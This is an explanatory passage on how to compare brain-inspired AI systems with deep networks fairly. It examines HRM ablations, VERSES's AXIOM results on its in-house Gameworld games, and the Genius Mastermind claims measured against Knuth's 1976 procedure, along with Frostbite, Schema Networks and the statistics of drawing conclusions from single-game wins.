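HRM's ablations show that the benefit of a brain-derived part depends on the rest of the system. With one pass, the two-module design added nothing over a plain transformer, and with more passes it added a few points. If ARC Prize had tested only one of these settings, it would have reached a different verdict on the hierarchy. Similarly, MAP's Monitor helped GPT-4 a lot but would help little with a model that rarely breaks the rules. A claim that a brain-derived part improved a system should therefore name the rest of the system.

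The parts that helped most also tend to have origins in both neuroscience and engineering. Engineers had already built loops that reuse the same layers, checks for illegal moves, and rules for starting where there are fewest options. The success of a part that both fields would recommend doesn't favour either one. The informative cases are parts that the brain suggests but an engineer would probably have left out. One is HRM's one-step gradient, which lowered its Sudoku score by about 30 points. Another is a learning rule that uses only local information, like the Graz planner's, and it has worked on small problems whose structure the designers largely provided. Running parts of a network at different speeds comes closest to a success, although engineers had already tried that too.

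Neuroscience can still deserve credit for a discovery even when the borrowed part isn't what makes the system work. The looped transformer had existed since 2018, but much of the current research on tiny looped networks began with HRM, including the work that removed its brain-inspired parts. Glass and colleagues describe TRM as growing out of HRM. This history gives some support to the claim that brain-inspired research is a good bet, because a team that looked to the cortex produced results that led others to reconsider a neglected design. It doesn't support the claim that deep networks lack something only the brain can supply, since HRM, TRM and their successors are all deep networks trained by gradient descent.

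## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size to find out whether the modules mattered. That was a fair test of the modules, but it couldn't show which system someone should use today or which line of research deserves funding next. People who call brain-inspired systems "better" may have any of these three questions in mind, and a test that is fair for one can be badly unfair for another.

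### Three questions that need different tests

Someone buying a robot to sort parcels wants to know which system performs better now. Each side should enter its best system, with whatever built-in knowledge, training data and tools help it, and the buyer should compare the systems' performance and cost. Removing one side's advantages to make the contest even would mislead the buyer.

To test whether the brain-derived part causes a system's advantage, a researcher has to compare two versions of the system that are equal in everything except that part. Both versions can be far worse than the best system available, because the test only concerns the difference between them.

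A funder such as Astera wants to know which approach will go further with more investment. To judge this, it needs to see how each approach improves with more experience, computation and research, which a single score can't show.

For the buyer, a transformer of HRM's size is the wrong comparison, because transformers keep improving as they grow and matching sizes removes that advantage. Comparing the best systems has the opposite problem, because it reveals little about an approach that few people have worked on. Neural networks, for example, would have lost many such comparisons in the years before ImageNet.

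### What a system knows before it starts

François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with training data. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for individual tasks, the proposal is roughly:

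intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution a system starts with, and experience is the share it gets from training. Generalising is harder when the test differs more from what the system practised on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill at a game whose difficulty of generalising is 0.5. One starts with 0.7 of the solution and gets 0.1 from playing. The other starts with 0.1 and gets 0.7 from playing. Both score 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so they are equally intelligent by this measure, although the first would seem to learn seven times as fast if we compared only their experience.

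Nobody can calculate the exact quantities in Chollet's formula, because he defined them using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. The formula also leaves out computation, so a system that takes a week over each move can score as well as one that answers at once. It is more useful as a guide to what researchers should report. Chollet also asked test designers to state what prior knowledge a test assumes, and to keep it close to what infants have, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

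In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much such knowledge helps people play a video game. They made a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, then made versions with the same underlying structure but disguised pictures. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, so nothing looked like a key or a spike. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. People typically finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 on the hardest disguised version. Knowing that the world contains objects, and that similar-looking things behave similarly, mattered more than recognising particular pictures.

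Much of people's advantage over networks in learning a new game may therefore come from prior knowledge, though probably not all of it. Players of the disguised game still needed only thousands of actions, while a deep-network agent that Dubey and colleagues tried needed millions even on the original. But those players already knew what a video game was and that pressing keys would move something.

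Researchers can deal with prior knowledge by giving both systems the same amount, disguising the task so that the knowledge doesn't help, or reporting the difference. A buyer can accept a reported difference, but anyone testing a brain-derived part needs to equalize the knowledge or disguise the task.

### Experience, computation, tools and tuning

Step counts can misstate how much experience an agent has had. Game-playing agents often repeat each action for several frames, so 10,000 steps may mean 10,000 frames for one agent and 40,000 for another. Step counts also omit any earlier training on other games and, for a language model, anything it learned from the game's manual.

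A fair comparison needs to report computation for training and for use separately, because systems can shift work between the two. One agent might use a lot of computation to learn and then act immediately, while another learns with little computation but plans for a long time before every move. Reporting only training computation would make the second agent look more efficient than it is.

Tools can also decide a result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped when it had a better harness. A buyer should let each system use the harness that suits it best, but researchers testing one part of a system should keep the harness the same.

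Tuning effort is the condition researchers most often leave out. Every learning system has settings, such as the size of its learning steps, that people choose by trying several. Suppose a system's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a team tries 20 settings that are all equally good. The best of the 20 runs will on average score about 9 points above a typical one. Rerunning the chosen setting from fresh random starting points removes this chance gain. But a team that tuned only its own system will also have found settings that are truly better, and rerunning does not remove that advantage.

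A reimplemented baseline may also differ from the original method. Mochi Lab's *stable worldmodel*, a blog post about software for testing world models, says that at least five recent papers contain their own versions of one standard planning method, written "with varying degrees of fidelity". The safest course is to use the code that the baseline's developers released, or to ask them to run it.

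### Failing a test and lacking an ability

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished *performance*, what a system does in a particular test, from *competence*, what it is able to do. The distinction applies to every comparison of this kind, because a system may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing. Firestone suggested putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

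The faint noise that fools image-recognition networks doesn't seem to fool people, but people usually look for as long as they like. In 2018 a team at Google showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations pushed them towards the same mistakes the networks make.

This distinction can become an excuse, since anyone can say that a failed system had the ability all along. Anyone who makes this claim should name what got in the system's way and predict that the system will succeed without that obstacle. OpenAI did this for Sol, and Sol's score rose.

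### AXIOM and its ten games

In June 2025 VERSES AI, a Canadian company whose chief scientist was Karl Friston, announced AXIOM, an agent based on Friston's theory of active inference. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two deep-network agents. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns a world model and practises inside it. BBF is model-free and among the fastest learners of that kind.

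AXIOM contains no neural network. In the game Explode, where the player slides a bucket to catch falling bombs, it works like this:

1. It groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size.
2. It sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that every bomb counts as the same kind of thing.
3. It keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or standing still. Each is a rule x′ = Dx + b, where x lists an object's features, including its position and speed, and D and b are constants. If no rule fits what it sees, it adds one.
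4. It records situations, including an object's type, its nearest neighbour, the distance between them, the action taken, the reward and the motion that followed. One record might be "bomb touches bucket, reward +1".
5. Every 500 steps it merges similar records into more general ones.
6. To choose a move, it imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions, scores each for expected reward plus a small bonus for the information it would gain, and plays the first action of the best.

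AXIOM is built on the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that they move in simple ways for stretches of time, and that only an object's nearest neighbour affects it. It learns everything else from play, including how many objects there are and what they do.

VERSES tested it on Gameworld 10k, ten arcade-style games that its own researchers designed. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes at human speed. Each score is the total reward, averaged over ten runs.

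| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

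The figures from Heins and colleagues show AXIOM ahead of both rivals on six games, level with the better one on two, and behind both on Cross and Drive, although they write that it matched or beat them in every game. Its leads on Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs. Its leads on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large, and are good evidence that AXIOM learned some games much faster than two strong deep networks did.

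Scores on Cross over 10,000 steps can be misleading because the game mostly rewards giving up early. The player has to cross eight lanes of traffic and loses a point for each collision. The version of AXIOM without the information bonus got the best total of any agent because it stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions.

### Which part of AXIOM earned the lead

The information bonus is the part of AXIOM's planning that comes most directly from active inference. Removing it raised the average score on eight of the ten games, though usually by less than the variation between runs. Without the bonus, AXIOM plans by maximising expected reward in a learned world model, as conventional planners do. Heins and colleagues expect the bonus to matter more in games that are hard to explore. They may be right, but the results on these ten games provide no evidence of it.

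Merging records matters more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, where the player roams the whole screen and has to learn that a coin is worth the same everywhere. Even without merging, AXIOM was far ahead of both deep networks on those two games. Friston and colleagues first developed the merging technique as a statistical tool for analysing brain scans, so it came from neuroscience but is not a finding about how brains work.

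The rest of the lead probably comes from the assumptions about objects, but no experiment in the paper removes them. The obvious control is a deep network that also starts with knowledge of objects. The paper cites several, including OC-STORM, a world model that receives objects already picked out of the image by another network. The closer OC-STORM came to AXIOM's performance, the more of the lead we could attribute to knowing about objects rather than to AXIOM's way of learning.

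One variant of AXIOM shows how much a single fact can raise scores. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. When the researchers set this distance by hand for each game, its average score rose on nine of the ten games. It went from −68 to −18 on Cross and from −49 to −22 on Drive, which turned AXIOM's two defeats into wins over both rivals. The researchers rightly left this variant out of their headline comparison.

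### Who chose the tasks

VERSES's blog post *AXIOM* describes the template that all ten games follow. Objects are single-coloured shapes that move in piecewise linear ways. They interact only when touching or nearly touching, with at most one interaction per frame, and any reward arrives in the same step as its cause. These are close to the assumptions built into the AXIOM agent, and the post acknowledges that the agent's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

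Chollet distinguished situations that are new to a system from situations that are new to both the system and its developers. AXIOM had never seen the ten games, but the people who chose its assumptions knew what the games would be like, so their choices built some knowledge of the test into the system.

The developers gave sensible reasons for not using Atari games, the usual choice. Atari games are old machine code, so researchers can't easily change their colours, collisions or physics to see how an agent adapts. They also have quirks. In Kaboom!, the game that inspired Explode, the counter that records a failure drops long after the player has missed the bombs, and in Pong the ball periodically disappears. VERSES says that such quirks are irrelevant to its research and would force researchers to add special fixes or train a separate network to connect rewards with distant causes.

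The first reason is a good one. The second is weaker, because connecting rewards with distant causes is one of the things people say brains do better than deep networks. AXIOM looks 32 steps ahead, or a little over two seconds of play, and doesn't estimate rewards beyond that. Games with immediate rewards hide this limit. Atari was also an option for the company, whose earlier product trained on several Atari games for two hours, according to The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge*.

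VERSES (2025) described the results less carefully in a press release than the paper did, calling the in-house games an "Atari Challenge" and AXIOM 39 times faster than DreamerV3. In the paper, 10,000 steps take AXIOM about 30 minutes and DreamerV3 two and a half hours, a factor of five. The larger figure probably compares the time each took to reach a target score, since the release reports 24,207 steps for DreamerV3. AXIOM has no advantage in computation over BBF. It takes 18 milliseconds per step to update its model, compared with BBF's 135, but another 252 to 534 to plan, which BBF doesn't do.

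According to the same press release, an outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics, validated the results. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses’ AXIOM*, reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on the same ten games and got nearly the same scores as before, with DreamerV3 ahead on Cross, Drive and Impact. This is useful evidence that the scores are repeatable, but the rerun did not cover other games, and the firm's independence is open to question. The report's cover lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, while the press release lists Agrawal at Soothsayer. Two weeks after the announcement, VERSES signed Soothsayer as the first reseller of its software, according to a headline on MarketBeat, an investor site.

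### What a neutral test would add

People with no stake in either side would write or choose the games and keep them hidden until both sides had submitted finished code. ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games come close to this. An established set such as Atari would also help, since BBF and DreamerV3 already have published scores on it.

A tester could write games that each break one of AXIOM's assumptions, for example by delaying each reward by a hundred steps, letting objects attract one another from across the screen, or giving them patterned surfaces. If AXIOM kept its lead after a change, the lead didn't depend on that assumption. Gameworld suits this because its games are short Python programs. VERSES mentions halving gravity and flipping the sign of rewards as possible changes, and the second would be close to the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. The published experiments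 changed only colours and shapes. Changed shapes barely affected AXIOM, while changed colours often set it back until it had relearned the objects. Neither change hurt BBF much, perhaps because it had learned too little by then for a change to disrupt.

A fair comparison would include deep networks that do better than DreamerV3 with little experience. A transformer-based agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) scored 69.66% on Craftax-classic, a 2D survival game, after a million steps. DreamerV3 scored 53.2% and people 65.0%. Human scores would also be useful for Gameworld. Its designers meant people to be able to solve the games within minutes, but their paper reports no human results.

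A fair comparison would also give each system the same amount of tuning. Heins and colleagues ran BBF and DreamerV3 mostly with settings their developers had published for other games, and tried 12 combinations of planning settings for AXIOM on Gameworld. The choice of combination made little difference, but they describe no similar search for BBF or DreamerV3. They also shrank the screen images for the deep networks, as those networks' developers do, while giving AXIOM the full-resolution images.

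### Why one budget misleads

A test at 10,000 steps favours systems that start fast. Here are the scores of two invented systems:

| Steps of experience | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 65 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 85 |

Whether A or B wins depends on the step budget. A researcher who stops at 10,000 steps will correctly report that A is twice as good, but one who runs for a million will correctly report that B wins by 17 points.

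Measuring how much experience each system needs to reach a target doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the target. If the target is 60, A reaches it in 10,000 steps and B in 100,000, so A is ten times as efficient. If the target is 70, B reaches it after about 250,000 steps (drawing a straight line between its last two scores, with steps on a logarithmic scale), and A doesn't reach it at all. Averaging the three scores gives A 64 and B 58, but only because two of the three budgets happen to fall below the point where the curves cross, which is around 170,000 steps on the same logarithmic scale.

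A fair report should show the whole curve and explain why a particular part of it matters. Someone whose robot has to learn in a stranger's kitchen should choose A, while someone with a fast simulator should choose B. To judge which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, we would also need to know what each one started with, since A may have had more built in.

Only the first row of such a table can be filled in for AXIOM. Heins and colleagues ran the two deep networks for 100,000 steps on Gold and Hunt, but they report no run of that length for AXIOM. On Hunt, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's 10,000-step score, so it could learn the game but needed more steps. DreamerV3 made no measurable progress on Hunt even after 100,000 steps. On Gold, both deep networks learned but levelled off below AXIOM's early score, which is some evidence that AXIOM's lead there would last.

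### Being fair to a young approach

A young approach may lose today only because it has had less development or because it suits current hardware poorly, a problem Hooker calls the hardware lottery. One remedy is to compare how much each approach improves when given the same additional research time, tuning runs and computation.

Which approach appears to improve faster can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten person-years of work raise a young approach from 20% of tasks solved to 40%, and a mature one from 80% to 84%. The young approach gained five times as many percentage points. But its failures fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, while the mature approach's fell by a fifth, from 20% to 16%. By that measure, the two are improving at nearly the same rate. Early gains are also often easier, because a new approach can borrow techniques that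 others worked out long ago. A rate of improvement is therefore better evidence when it holds up over several rounds of work, or when the gains come from what is distinctive about the approach.

A system can improve through more experience or through more research on its design. System A levels off as it plays more, but researchers might still find a better version next year. For a funder, improvement through research matters more, and it takes longer to measure.

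VERSES, the company that developed AXIOM, may never produce that record. In June 2026 VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to discontinue its AI research and development after a review of its business and market. This is weak evidence about the method, because companies also abandon good ideas. The code is available under an academic licence, so other researchers could still run the missing tests.

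Supporters of a young approach should also define success in advance, because otherwise they can blame every disappointment on the approach's immaturity. They should specify the mechanism, the tasks, the budgets, the rival system and a date. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2028 a system with a brain-derived learning rule will match the best deep network of that time on 20 hidden games, at three budgets, with a tenth of the experience and no more computation. They might also predict that the system will lose at least half of that advantage when a standard rule replaces the brain-derived one. Missing the target would count against that learning rule, but not against everything else that researchers might borrow from the brain.

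Defenders of deep networks should meet the same standard. If they claim that more training will fix a failure, they should say how much more training it will take and by when.

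## What results on a single game can and cannot show

Six months before it announced AXIOM, VERSES AI promoted another product, Genius, with results from one game. VERSES (2024) reported that Genius had solved 100 out of 100 rounds of Mastermind, a code-breaking board game, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had solved 71. In early 2025 the company reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had solved 45. VERSES's chief executive, Gabriel René, said the comparison with o1-preview showed the limits of language-based models at precise logical reasoning, and that Mastermind was indicative of the reasoning needed in cybersecurity and financial forecasting.

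### What one win proves

A win at one game proves that a system of that kind can do that task, which refutes any claim that no such system could. AlphaGo's win over a top professional in 2016 proved that a program built on deep networks could play Go at that level, and no later loss could change that. Genius's win at Mastermind is much less informative in this way, because nobody doubted that a program could solve the game, which a computer had done in 1976.

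Winning at one game doesn't show that a program has a general ability. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) illustrates this with two older programs, neither of which could have played the other's game. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, took its openings from a book that drew on more than 700,000 grandmaster games and many of its endings from a database. In between, it scored positions with an 8,000-term formula that people had tuned by hand. Chinook, which beat a human world champion at checkers, relied on stored results for 39 trillion positions and did not learn.

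We routinely infer people's general abilities from how well they play a game, and the inference often works. Someone who quickly picks up Mastermind probably has a good memory and reasons carefully, because nobody is born knowing how to play it. Programs are different, as Chollet argued, because engineers can build the skill into them directly.

A single win doesn't show why the winner won, or what the loser could have done under other conditions. The Mastermind tests illustrate both problems.

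### The two Mastermind tests

In Mastermind, one player hides a code, which is a row of coloured pegs, and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the guesser gets a black peg for every colour in the right place and a white peg for every right colour in the wrong place. VERSES used four positions and six colours and allowed ten guesses. It told R1 that colours could repeat, which makes this the standard game, with 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes.

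The figures come from VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, "Mastermind"* and VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*.

| | Genius | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds solved, out of 100 | 100 | 71 | 45 |
| Average guesses | 5.6 | 6.1 (solved rounds only) | 8.5 |
| Average time per round | 3.1 seconds | 345 seconds (solved rounds only) | 934 seconds |
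| Cost of 100 rounds | about $0.05 | $263 | $38.94 |

o1-preview's average of 6.1 guesses looks better because it leaves out the model's failures. Counting each failure as ten guesses raises the average to about 7.2. The 100 rounds also included repeated puzzles. The hidden code was green-yellow-purple-orange in 25 of o1-preview's rounds, and the model solved it 18 times. For the R1 test, VERSES reused Genius's earlier results.

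None of this changes who won. Genius was more reliable than either model, and far faster and cheaper.

### The baseline that VERSES left out

The computer scientist Donald Knuth published a procedure for this game almost 50 years earlier, in *The Computer as Master Mind* (1976), and proved that it always finds the code in five guesses or fewer. The procedure keeps a list of the codes that fit all the answers so far. For each possible guess, it works out the largest number of codes that any answer could leave on the list, and it picks the guess for which that number is smallest. If several guesses tie, it prefers one that could be the code.

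Write the colours as the digits 1 to 6. Opening with 1122 leaves at most 256 codes, whereas opening with 1234 can leave 312, so the procedure opens with 1122. Here is a round from Knuth's article, in which the hidden code is 3632:

| Guess | Answer | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 |
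| 3632 | 4 black | solved |

The fourth guess, 1462, can't be the code, because the opening guess would then have earned two black pegs instead of one. Knuth's program chose it because it gets a different answer for each of the seven remaining codes, and no guess from among those seven would do that.

Knuth's procedure takes 4.478 guesses on average. Koyama and Lai (1993), in *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy*, searched the game exhaustively and found that the best possible average is 4.340. A simpler baseline guesses at random among the codes that fit the answers so far. It averages 4.64, according to a survey of earlier results in Berghman, Goossens and Leus, *Efficient solutions for Mastermind using genetic algorithms*.

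Genius averaged 5.6 guesses at Mastermind. An unlucky set of codes can't explain this, because Knuth's 1976 procedure solves any code in at most five. Genius also needed about one more guess on average than a player who chooses at random among the codes still consistent with the feedback. VERSES compared Genius only with language models, which made an ordinary result look exceptional.

### What the win says about active inference

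*Canadian AI beats DeepSeek in challenges that you can also play* (Brown, 2025) quotes VERSES's chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, crediting Genius's reasoning to "a Bayesian approach and Active Inference". But in Mastermind, both Bayesian updating and active inference, Friston's theory behind AXIOM, amount to familiar engineering methods.

A Bayesian program updates the probability of each code c after each answer:

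P(c | answer) ∝ P(answer | c) × P(c)

Every code starts with a probability of 1/1,296. The answers are always accurate, so P(answer | c) is 1 if code c fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the guess 1122 gets one black peg, each of the 256 codes that fit has a probability of 1/256 and the rest have 0. Updating the probabilities this way is the same as crossing codes off Knuth's list.

Active inference would also favour guesses that reduce uncertainty. For exact answers, the expected information from a guess is

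H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer, and one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Two computer scientists, Bestavros and Belal, published a Mastermind strategy based on information theory in 1986. An active-inference player and an information-theory player would make much the same choices, so a win by either wouldn't favour Friston's theory over the older method.

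It's also doubtful that Genius chose its guesses to gain the most information. Every code is equally likely at the start, so a player with that goal should open with the guess that has the highest H. Based on how many codes each answer would leave, H is about 2.89 bits for 1122 and 3.06 for 1234. Genius opened with two reds and two blues, the same pattern as 1122, in all 100 rounds. It may have used another rule or an approximation.

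VERSES's description of Genius suggests one possible explanation for the extra guesses. Genius calculates the probability of each colour in each position, which can lose information about which colours go together. If only red-green and green-red remain possible in a two-position game, each colour has a 50% chance in each position, so the impossible red-red looks as plausible as the two real candidates.

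VERSES could have tested whether active inference helped by keeping Genius's list of valid codes and picking from it at random. The published average for random picks suggests that this would have done better than Genius did. The win is therefore evidence that software which keeps an exact list of possibilities is more reliable at this game than two early reasoning models working in text. It gives almost no support to active inference, and none to the broader idea that machines should copy the brain.

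### Why a failure is harder to interpret

A win requires every part of the setup to work, so one faulty part can cause a loss. VERSES's account of R1 includes several possible faults. With the first prompts, R1 guessed numbers instead of colours and repeated guesses, so VERSES rewrote the instructions. The final version explained the pegs, gave the ten-guess limit and told R1 not to repeat itself. R1 still made the same guess five times in one round. VERSES's published opening prompt for o1-preview included none of these details.

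VERSES also sent R1's earlier private reasoning back to it with every new request, although DeepSeek's instructions for its own service told developers to leave that reasoning out. Keeping it helped OpenAI's models in ARC-AGI-3, so the same harness feature can help one model and perhaps hurt another. Nobody ran R1 both ways on Mastermind, so the effect on its 45% result is unknown.

VERSES acknowledged that o1-preview would probably have solved every round if it had been allowed more than ten guesses. Its 29 failures therefore show that it used its guesses inefficiently, not that it couldn't work out the code.

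The opposing models also improved quickly. In *MastermindEval* (March 2025), Golde, Haller and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds at each of several sizes. On the standard game, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86% of rounds and the older GPT-4o solved 33%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 71% and 45% because the prompts were different from VERSES's. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did not have the weakness that René attributed to language-based models in general.

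Golde and colleagues also tested whether models could draw conclusions from guesses they had not chosen. They used Knuth's procedure to play rounds until only one code remained possible, then asked the model to name it. On the standard game, o3-mini got 99% right and GPT-4o 3%. At least part of GPT-4o's difficulty was therefore in combining the feedback from the guesses.

Varying the difficulty helps to rule out a faulty interface as the cause of a low score. GPT-4o won every round with two positions and four colours, so it could evidently follow the rules and the answer format, which makes its low score on the larger game more informative. Varying the difficulty also shows where o3-mini begins to struggle. It solved 60% of rounds with six positions and eight colours and 29% with seven positions and nine colours.

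A language model able to run programs can also write Knuth's procedure and use it. By 2026, coding agents were writing working simulations of games without being told the rules. VERSES's result provides little evidence about such systems.

### A hundred rounds are one sample of games

Playing 100 rounds of Mastermind gives a precise estimate, but only of how well a system plays Mastermind. If the codes were a random sample, Genius's perfect record would be good evidence that it solves at least 97% of codes within ten guesses. On the same assumption, o1-preview's rate is between about 61% and 79%. The gap is too large to be luck, but 25 rounds used the same code, which makes these ranges less reliable.

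But the claim that one kind of system reasons or plans better than another is about many tasks. Mastermind counts as one observation no matter how many rounds the systems play, just as asking one person 100 questions isn't the same as surveying 100 people.

Suppose testers draw n games at random from a large collection, and system A would beat system B on a fraction p of the collection. The chance that A wins all n games is pⁿ. If A does win them all, the usual 95% standard rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%, so the lowest value left is 0.05^(1/n).

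| Record | Lowest win rate it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

After a single win, A might still lose 19 games out of 20. That calculation assumes the game was drawn at random, but VERSES chose it, so the win is even weaker evidence. Thiruvengada called Mastermind "the perfect choice for this test".

Testing many games creates a different problem, because each test adds another chance of a false finding. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a tester applies a statistical test to each game that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Over ten independent games, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that ran ten such comparisons and publicised only a win would fairly often claim an advantage that did not exist. One remedy is to make each test stricter. An error rate of 0.5% per game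 reduces the chance of any false finding to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. Another is to announce beforehand a single measure that covers all ten games.

### How much one win should change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that systems like Genius reason better than deep networks over a wide range of tasks, and then you hear that one of them won on a single game. How much you should raise your estimate depends on how likely you would have been to hear about such a win even if these systems did not reason better.

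Say the win had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it's false. The second number is high because a company can choose a game that suits its product. Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24%.

The win barely matters. Now suppose that outsiders chose the game after the developers had frozen the system, so that a false claim would have produced a win only one time in ten:

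0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%.

A system could get the same score on a game with or without the claimed ability. Most of the evidence for the ability comes from how hard winning would have been without it.

Repeating an easy test is a slow way to become convinced. Five wins on games that the company chose would raise the claim's probability from 20% to about 47%, even if the results were independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Two wins on independent games that outsiders chose would raise it from 20% to about 95%. A loss on an outsiders' game would also count more against the claim, lowering the 20% to about 3%, compared with about 8% for a loss on a game the company chose.

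A sceptic and a supporter will disagree about how likely a program is to win if active inference is a good theory of reasoning, and how likely if it is not. For Mastermind, however, anyone who knows Knuth's procedure should put the two probabilities close together, because a program that keeps a correct list of the codes still possible will win either way. So someone who gave the theory a 20% chance of being good before the result should stay near 20%.

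### Frostbite, and choosing a game that the network fails

Critics of deep networks can also choose a convenient game. Lake and colleagues chose Frostbite as a challenge, a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo, then has to reach the igloo before time runs out. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 deep network for Atari games, played each game for about 924 hours of game time, but on Frostbite it scored less than 10% of what a professional game tester scored after about two hours of practice.

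Improved versions reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but they learned slowly. One scored below 3.5% after two hours (random play scores about 1.5%), 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on video. Within 15 to 20 minutes they scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single sessions, against the professional's average of 4,335. This was an informal experiment on two people with a lifetime of other experience, but they learned in far fewer hours.

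DQN's performance on Frostbite was not typical, though. DQN matched or beat human-level play on 29 of the 49 Atari games that DeepMind tried, and Lake and colleagues chose Frostbite because DQN had particular trouble with it. Results on Frostbite alone would lead readers to underestimate DQN, much as results on Mastermind alone would lead them to overestimate Genius.

Later deep networks did much better. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Frostbite, though it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. Two years later another DeepMind agent did the same with 390 million frames, a 200-fold reduction. In 2023 BBF, one of the two networks in the AXIOM comparison, scored about 2,400 on Frostbite after two hours of play, about 55% of the professional's score. The scoring procedures differed somewhat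 from the earlier ones, but going from under 3.5% to about 55% in the same playing time is a big improvement. So DQN's failure reflected its own design and training, not a limit on deep networks in general. Humans still learn the game faster, but by a smaller margin than before.

Lake and colleagues also proposed changing the player's goal in Frostbite. A person can try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a few points, or finish each level at the last possible moment, and can switch between these goals immediately. DQN learned action values for the ordinary score, so it would need retraining for a new goal. Changing the goal is like making a rat's food worthless in a devaluation experiment. Comparing a player's first attempts under the old and new goals gives much better evidence about planning than counting the hours the player took to learn the original game.

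### Changing one game on purpose

A single game is more useful as a test when researchers change one thing about it at a time. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company Vicarious, did this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks.

The Schema Network works with objects and causes. A separate vision system lists the objects on the screen and their features. The network then learns rules called schemas, such as "if the ball is moving down and is just above the paddle, it will move up next". A schema applies only when all its conditions hold, but any one of several schemas can produce the same effect. The learning procedure adds schemas that are never wrong on the recorded play and that explain events the existing ones missed, favoring schemas with few conditions.

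The Schema Network plans backward from a future reward. It finds a schema that would produce the reward, then looks for schemas that would bring about the necessary conditions, and continues until it reaches an action it can take now. Kansky and colleagues compared it with A3C, a model-free deep-network agent, and Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C built to carry learning from one task to another. After training on ordinary Breakout, the Schema Network could play several altered versions without more training. They report that it learned faster and transferred better than the deep networks.

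The altered versions are informative because each requires something different:

| Change to Breakout | What a player needs to cope with it |
|---|---|
| The paddle is in a slightly different place | Knowledge of how ball and paddle interact, wherever they are on the screen |
| A wall stands in the middle | A way to aim around an obstacle |
| There are several balls to juggle | The ability to apply what it knows about one ball to each of them |
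| Half the bricks cost points | Choices that depend on the current value of each outcome |

Two agents can have the same score on ordinary Breakout for different reasons. One may have learned which movement goes with which picture, while the other may have learned how the ball bounces. Moving the paddle slightly should lower the first agent's score much more than the second's, so scores on the altered game can distinguish them. The version in which some bricks take away points resembles the devaluation test, provided the agent has already learned which bricks do so.

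The results still depend on what Kansky and colleagues supplied. They gave the system a ready-made list of objects, which is a large advantage. Each schema uses only nearby objects, and the learning method assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result. Both assumptions suit Breakout. All the altered versions also come from one game, so success on them is good evidence that the system learned how Breakout works but weak evidence that it would learn a very different task, such as running a kitchen.

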